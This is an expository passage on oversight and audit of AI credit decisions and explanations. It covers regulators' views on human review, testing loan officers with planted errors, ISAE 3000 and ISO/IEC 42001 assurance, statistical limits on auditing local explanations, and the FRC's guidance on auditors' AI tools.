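Bansal and colleagues had less success with showing people the case for the AI's second most likely answer whenever its confidence was low. As intended, people agreed with the AI less often in those cases. Their final answers were not significantly more accurate, though, since doubting the AI did not give them the knowledge to find the right answer.

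### What supervisors said about human review in 2026

A *human in the loop* is usually a person who must approve a system's decisions before they take effect. In 2026, financial authorities expressed doubts about relying on such approval. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, thought retaining overall accountability was more important. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said that relying on a person for every action by an AI agent is "unlikely to be realistic".

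The FSB published draft sound practices for consultation the same month. It distinguishes meaningful oversight, in which people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, from "tick-the-box" compliance. It proposes that firms reward the quality of reviewers' decisions, track when reviewers override the AI, and assess whether the oversight is effective.

The same draft lists increased human oversight among the controls a firm can use when it cannot fully explain a model. This is a sensible way to catch obvious errors, but officers without a usable explanation must redo the work to find subtler ones. A firm that relies on this control should therefore give them time to do so.

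In September, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly concluded that the "mere presence" of a human is not enough for meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach their own view. Crick adds that they need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

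None of these statements sets a minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors. Override records are the most readily available evidence, but they cannot supply one either. If officers overturn 1% of recommendations, the model may be excellent or the officers may be approving whatever it recommends.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

An organisation can tell these two possibilities apart by planting errors and counting how many its reviewers catch. The lender could do this in five steps:

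1. Choose errors that have happened before or that would do serious harm, and confirm that an officer could find each one from the file.
2. Build them into invented applications, so that no real applicant gets a wrong decision.
3. Mix these with ordinary work, along with invented applications on which the model's recommendation is known to be right.
4. Decide at random which officers see an explanation with each case.
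5. Record each officer's decision, reasons and time taken.

The officers should know that the lender runs such tests, but not which cases are planted. The lender should also keep planted errors rare. If one case in five contained an error, officers would soon become more suspicious than usual, and the test would overstate their normal catch rate.

Researchers can run a separate test by planting faults in the explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the feature attributions in ten cases, so that the scores were attached to the wrong features, and did not tell the clinicians. The clinicians first chose an insulin dose without help, then with the AI's suggested dose, and finally with the faulty explanation as well. The same test could be used with loan officers. If they accept shuffled reasons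 as readily as real ones, they are probably not using the reasons to judge the recommendation.

Suppose the lender plants 60 errors and its officers catch 42, or 70%. The true catch rate for errors like these could be from about 57% to 80%. To compare officers with and without explanations, the lender would need about 160 planted errors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 55% and 70%. It would need more if a few officers handled most of the errors.

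The lender should also separate the results by type of error:

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| The model treats a monthly income as an annual one | 15 of 15 |
| The model counts the same debt twice | 14 of 15 |
| The model applies an old lending policy | 10 of 15 |
| The model reads another person's credit file | 3 of 15 |

From these results, the lender could claim that its officers reliably notice the income error, but not that they would catch other kinds of error that it had not planted. It should stop relying on them to notice a wrong credit file. The explanation may even make that error harder to spot, because the reasons will match the file the model used. Software that compares the name, address and date of birth on the two documents would be a better control than asking the officers to be more careful.

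## How do auditors use explanations as evidence?

A lender that plants errors in its own credit files may find that its officers miss 12 of 15 wrong files, but a regulator or customer has only the lender's word for that result. Auditors check such statements so that other people can rely on them. Explanations are awkward audit evidence because the organisation being audited usually produces them.

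### Who checks what

Several kinds of reviewer might look at the same refusal letters, each with a different question:

| Reviewer | Question about the letters | Who relies on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model validator | Does the method find the factors that drove the score? | The lender's managers |
| Internal auditor | Did staff follow the lender's rules for producing and checking letters? | The lender's board and its supervisor |
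| External assurance provider | Is the lender's statement about its letters free from material error? | The intended readers of the provider's report |
| Certifier | Does the lender's system for managing AI meet a published standard? | Anyone who relies on the certificate |

Validators usually know the model best, because they can run it, retrain it and question its developers. But they work for the lender, and so do the internal auditors, whose work the OCC's framework counts as part of assurance. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, point out that outsiders don't regard internal audits as independent and rarely see the results.

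Bodies that certify AI management systems must be more independent of their clients. Under ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), they cannot consult for a client on managing AI or carry out its internal audits, even if they call the audits "inspections".

The EU's AI Act also provides for *notified bodies*, independent organisations that check some high-risk systems before they go on sale. A company that sells credit-scoring systems won't normally need one, because the Act lets it assess its own compliance.

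Buyers of external assurance also have to judge the provider. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and describes the quality of their services as unclear.

### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

External providers often work under *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, the general international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) published it in 2013.

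Before accepting the work, the practitioner must make sure there are suitable *criteria*, or benchmarks for judging the claim. "The model's principal reasons" is too vague until the lender defines it, for instance as the four factors that most lowered the score compared with applicants who only just passed. Criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the report's readers must be able to see them. The IAASB rejects descriptions such as "substantial compliance", so a lender could not ask for assurance that its letters are "broadly faithful".

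The practitioner then needs *sufficient appropriate evidence*. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, which depends on how relevant and reliable it is. A large quantity may not make up for poor quality. If the lender's software used the wrong baseline, 10,000 of its attribution charts would be no better evidence than ten.

The IAASB gives some rules of thumb about reliability but warns that they have important exceptions. Evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from outside the organisation, if the practitioner obtained it directly, or if it is documented. Evidence from inside the organisation is more reliable when the relevant controls work. By these rules, a chart from the lender's own software is fairly weak evidence, and the auditor's own calculation from the lender's model is stronger. A log that the system recorded at the time of a decision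 is also stronger evidence than an engineer's memory of that decision.

Evidence from different sources is more convincing together, when it agrees, than separately. An auditor can be more confident in the reasons calculated for a loan decision if changing the application affects the decision as expected from those reasons. Agreement between SHAP and LIME adds much less confidence if the lender ran both with the same faulty data.

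Auditors also ask managers for written statements, which are necessary but never enough on their own. A language model's rationale deserves no more weight as evidence of what led to its answer than a manager's written statement does in an audit.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

A report under ISAE 3000 gives one of two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states an opinion, for example that the lender's claim is correct in all material respects.

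For *limited assurance*, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk. The practitioner usually concludes that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. Readers can easily mistake this for an opinion that the claim is right. The work must still increase readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

An omission can be an error at either level, so a letter that gives three true reasons but leaves out the most important one could count as a misstatement.

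A report on an *agreed-upon procedures* engagement can look like an assurance report, but it gives no assurance. The client and the accountant agree on a list of checks, and the accountant reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. A supplier might truthfully report that an accounting firm "tested 50 explanations" when the firm only confirmed that 50 files each contained an explanation.

### A followed process and a correct explanation

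Suppose the lender's rules require software to calculate the reasons for every refusal and a manager to read 20 letters a month. An auditor could find that staff followed both rules all year. The reasons could still be wrong, because the manager can see only whether a letter looks sensible. The auditor can check the reasons only by comparing them with the model.

Evidence about the process still matters. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner who gives reasonable assurance must test controls when other procedures alone cannot provide enough evidence. For example, a sample of letters cannot show that nobody replaced the model between two sampled dates, but change logs and access controls might.

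Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 provides assurance about a process. ISO says the standard sets requirements for establishing, running and continually improving an *AI management system*, which is an organisation's policies, objectives and processes for developing, providing or using AI. The certifier assesses that system and does not certify that any particular explanation is correct.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can provide little evidence about a model's outputs. According to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the certified "organisation" can be a single department, and a new company may be able to seek certification before it is fully operational. Such a company could have a suitable policy on explaining refusals before it has made any decisions to which the policy applies.

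Certifiers must state on the certificate that it does not authorise labelling of products, processes or services. A supplier that advertises a "42001-certified credit model" is therefore claiming more than the certificate allows. A separate product certification scheme can use the certificate, but someone still has to assess the product.

A buyer should ask which parts of the supplier's business the certificate covers. The certificate is also based on a particular version of the *statement of applicability*, the list of controls the supplier has chosen to apply, and the buyer should ask which one. The buyer should also check whether the certifier is accredited. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, gave the British Standards Institution (BSI) its first accreditation for certifying to ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS checks BSI's competence and impartiality, and BSI checks the client's management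 system, but neither has to recalculate the reasons in a refusal letter.

The best-known published audits of AI systems do not test whether the reasons given to individuals are right. ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, which Verma and colleagues cite as an example, looked for racial bias in the scores. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish summaries of independent bias audits, which compare how often the tools select people from different groups. Internal auditors may have tested whether individual reasons are right, but organisations rarely publish internal audit findings.

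### When the audited organisation supplies the explanations

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish situations where people share an interest in a good explanation from those where their interests conflict. Developers looking for a fault in their own model want its explanations to be right. But a bank has little to gain from giving a refused applicant an explanation that would help them prove discrimination.

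They argue that a complex model generally has no single true reason for an output. The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings and the comparison data, and several choices may be reasonable. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. On another dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. An organisation can also deliberately make its explanations misleading.

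An applicant who disputes a reason may therefore be unable to prove it wrong. This is a serious problem when nobody has defined a correct reason, but suitable criteria partly solve it. If the lender has to publish its definition of a principal reason in advance, it cannot pick a convenient baseline for each case, and an auditor can say that a letter is wrong by that definition. Someone still has to judge whether the definition is fair.

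Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the organisation's explanations and test its decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups using independently chosen data. This is good advice for finding discrimination, but it is less useful where the law entitles people to reasons, because the examiner then needs to know whether the reasons given are correct.

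### How much data an outsider needs

Customers or campaigners might try to check a lender by pooling the letters that explain its decisions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked how many cases such a group would need. Their auditor has a random sample of cases, with the decision and explanation for each, but no access to the model.

In their framework, an explanation consists of a region R around the case and a simple rule g that should match the model f inside that region. The lender might write, "We refuse applicants with incomes under £25,000 and debts over £15,000." The region contains everyone who fits that description, and the rule is "refuse". The explanation's error is:

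local error = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R ]

Here x′ is another applicant drawn at random from the population. To estimate the error, the auditor must find other applicants in the region and count how many the lender approved.

Suppose the auditor has 10,000 cases. If the description fits 1 applicant in 100, about 100 of the cases will fit it, which is enough for a useful estimate. If it fits 1 in a million, the chance that the cases include another such applicant is about 1%. Even if the lender had made up that explanation, the auditor would probably find nothing to contradict it.

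Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove a general version of this. The auditor wants to estimate the share of explanations whose local error is above some limit. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region, and ε the auditor's tolerance for error in the estimate. If the number of cases is below

c / (ε × λ^(1 − kε))

where c and k are constants, then whatever method the auditor uses, there is some model and set of explanations for which the estimate has at least a one in three chance of being too inaccurate. For small tolerances, the number of cases needed is roughly proportional to 1/λ, so regions half the size need about twice the data. A second theorem shows that an auditor can succeed with roughly that much data.

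The region an explanation covers can become tiny as the number of features grows. In an artificial example with data on three nested spheres, a straight-line explanation of a case on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or covers a region containing at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is less than one case in a billion.

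These results describe the worst case, and some explanations are easier to audit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that Anchors, a method that looks for large regions where the model's decision rarely changes, can produce auditable explanations for tables with few features. Their framework does not cover SHAP, because a SHAP explanation doesn't specify a region or a rule. They stress that passing an audit is only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can match the model and still mislead people.

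They conclude that an auditor needs more access to verify explanations of complex models, perhaps to the model's parameters or its training data. Even being able to choose the inputs would help. The auditor could then submit invented applications concentrated in one small region of the input space, but would have to make sure they resembled real ones.

### Access to documents, queries and weights

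Auditors can have several kinds of access, often in combination:

| Access | What the auditor can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, such as policies, validation reports and logs | Whether staff followed the rules, and which model version they recorded | Whether the documents describe the model correctly |
| Queries, in which the auditor submits applications and receives decisions and reasons | Whether changing a stated factor changes the decision, and how different groups fare | Whether the same model made the past decisions |
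| Weights and code, which let the auditor run a separate copy of the model | Whether independently calculated reasons match the letters | Whether the copy is the model in use, and whether the definition of a reason is fair |

The auditor can test whether a query reaches the right model by resubmitting a few hundred logged applications and comparing the new scores with the logged ones. A mismatch would need an explanation, though a language model's scores may vary from run to run even when the model is the same.

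Having the weights helps most with models that the auditor can analyse exactly, such as decision trees. With a large language model, the auditor can examine activations, but irrelevant findings may end up in the report, as they did with white-box evidence packages. Bordt and colleagues point out that even an examiner with the code and training data cannot determine which of two reasonable explanations is correct.

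Verma and colleagues define *auditability* as a system's capacity to be evaluated systematically and independently against set standards, whether or not it is explainable. A lender with excellent records and an opaque model could pass an audit of its record-keeping but fail an audit of the letters that explain its decisions to applicants.

Organisations often restrict access to information about their AI systems. According to the UK government, assurance providers report that this lack of information makes their work harder. Clients may want to protect trade secrets, prioritise getting products to market, or not realise how risky their systems are. Some fear that sharing too much could make their systems less secure.

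Before a certification audit under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier must ask what relevant information, such as source code, the client will withhold. If the certifier cannot audit the management system adequately without that information, the audit cannot go ahead until the client arranges access. Under ISAE 3000, practitioners generally must not accept an assurance engagement if the client's restrictions look certain to prevent them from reaching a conclusion.

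### An assurance case for the lender's letters

The imaginary lender now uses a boosted-tree model with 30 features and wants to publish the claim, "Applicants we refuse receive the model's principal reasons." It hires an external auditor to give reasonable assurance on that claim for January to June, when the model refused 6,000 people. The lender gives the auditor a copy of every model version used in that period.

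The lender defines the principal reasons as the factors, up to four, with the most negative Shapley values when the baseline is applicants who only just passed. The claim then depends on five sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The definition is suitable | The lender adopted it before January, and it resembles a method in the commentary on Regulation B |
| The software applies the definition correctly | The auditor calculates the reasons separately for a sample of refusals |
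| The software explains the model version that made the decision | Version numbers in the decision log and the letter log |
| The stated factors affected the decision | Replacement tests on the same sample |
| Applicants received these reasons | Copies of the letters sent, matched to the refusals |

The auditor draws 300 refusals at random from the decision log, because a sample from the folder of letters would miss any applicant who never got a letter. The lender has no say in which cases the auditor picks.

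If the auditor brings in a machine learning specialist to do the calculations, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to evaluate that person's competence and objectivity, and whether the work is adequate. The auditor remains responsible for the conclusion.

For 291 of the 300 refusals, the auditor's calculation gives the same reasons as the letter. The nine that don't match all date from between 1 and 21 April. According to the change log, the lender began using a retrained model on 1 April, but the letter software kept explaining the old one until 22 April. The sub-claim about model versions is therefore false for those three weeks, which makes the lender's original claim false.

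The model refused 700 people during that time, and 35 of them were in the sample. The old and new versions happened to give the same reasons for 26 of the 35. The true error rate for those weeks is probably between 14% and 42%, or roughly 100 to 300 wrong letters. A manager who read them would probably not have noticed, because every letter gave a plausible reason.

A limited assurance engagement could easily have missed the fault. The sample suggests that about 3% of all the letters were wrong. At that rate, an auditor who recalculated 25 letters would have had a 47% chance of finding no errors, compared with about 1 in 10,000 for one who recalculated 300. ISAE 3000 doesn't prescribe sample sizes, so a reader should check the report for the size used.

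Normally, the lender could not exclude three weeks just because the errors occurred then. Here the change log, which staff wrote before the auditor drew the sample, independently confirms when the fault began and ended. The other 265 cases passed every test, so the lender can make a narrower claim:

"From January to June, except 1 to 21 April, applicants refused by our model received a list of up to four factors that most lowered their scores compared with applicants who only just passed."

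With no errors in 265 cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.1% of the other 5,300 letters were wrong. That could still be almost 60 letters, and the auditor has to judge whether that many errors would be material.

The new claim covers only refusals made by the model, because a loan officer who refused an application may have had other reasons. It also replaces "the principal reasons" with the lender's definition of them, which can leave out factors that matter only in combination. The lender therefore needs separate legal advice on whether its definition satisfies Regulation B. It should recalculate the reasons for all 700 April refusals and correct the wrong letters. The auditor could then test the corrections.

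### Vendor models and new versions

If the lender had bought its model, the auditor might not have had a copy of it or the vendor's change log. The vendor may offer its own assurance report. The lender should check which version of the model and which dates the report covers, what criteria the practitioner used and what exceptions they found. A favourable report on the vendor's data security, for example, is not evidence about the reasons in the letters.

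Queries can make up for some of the missing access. Under the IAASB's rules, being unable to carry out one procedure does not limit the audit if another provides enough evidence. The auditor could run the replacement tests through queries. These tests might show that the stated factors affected the decisions, but not that they were the most important. If the lender insisted on the stronger claim, the auditor would have to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw.

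Each new version also needs new evidence. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner's conclusion about a process normally covers only the period in the report and doesn't predict whether the process will keep working. The AIQI Consortium knows of no widely adopted standard that fully covers how to keep performance consistent when an organisation retrains a model, so the lender has to decide for itself what to retest.

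It could run the same 500 past refusals through the old and new versions before each release and investigate any case where the reasons change. Its software could also block any letter if the model that made the decision and the model being explained have different version numbers. That control would have prevented the April errors, and an auditor could test it by trying to produce a mismatched letter in a test system.

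### When auditors use AI themselves

Financial auditors also need explanations of the AI tools they use to examine company accounts. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), issued its first guidance on this in June 2025, alongside a review of how the six largest audit firms approve new technology (FRC, 2025).

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) describes an imaginary firm that uses AI to look for fraud in a retailer's journals, which are entries in its accounting records. The tool flags unusual entries. The firm decides its auditors need to know which features made an entry look unusual, so they can choose suitable follow-up work. If the firm uses a neural network, it can add SHAP or LIME to supply this information.

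In the example, the tool flags several journals because their values are unusual for entries with that description posted at that time. The auditors find that the values are correct. They then wonder whether the other journals with the same description are the unusual ones, and discover that someone had recorded the descriptions wrongly. The transactions are genuine, but the auditors would have been less likely to look at the unflagged journals if the tool had listed the suspicious ones without giving reasons.

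The explanation here gives auditors a lead, and their evidence about fraud comes from examining the journals. The user and the provider of the explanation also both want it to be right. An approximate explanation is more acceptable here than in a refusal letter, where the recipient can't inspect the model or the other applications.

The FRC asks for tools to be "appropriately explainable" and accepts that what this means will vary with the use. It allows approximate, post hoc explanations of how inputs influence outputs. Firms should document how they designed a tool to be explainable enough for its purpose, its version history, and why they are confident that it works. They may need less documentation if auditors check everything the tool produces against its sources. The guidance is not prescriptive, and the FRC still assesses firms against the existing auditing and quality management standards.

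For tools from outside suppliers, a firm may have to judge explainability from whatever information it can get. It may also rely on independent assurance that the tool works as intended. If the supplier updates a tool continuously without version numbers, the firm should document how it ensures the tool remains suitable.

In March 2026, the FRC published a second set of guidance, on generative and agentic tools. It covers how firms can reduce the risks these tools pose to audit quality. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator.

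Explanations of flagged entries cannot help auditors find a fraudulent entry that the tool never flagged. A tool that looks for unusual entries might miss a fraud that someone repeats every week, because the repetition makes it look normal. The firm in the FRC's example therefore also runs fixed rules that pick out journals posted to unusual combinations of accounts, however often those combinations occur.
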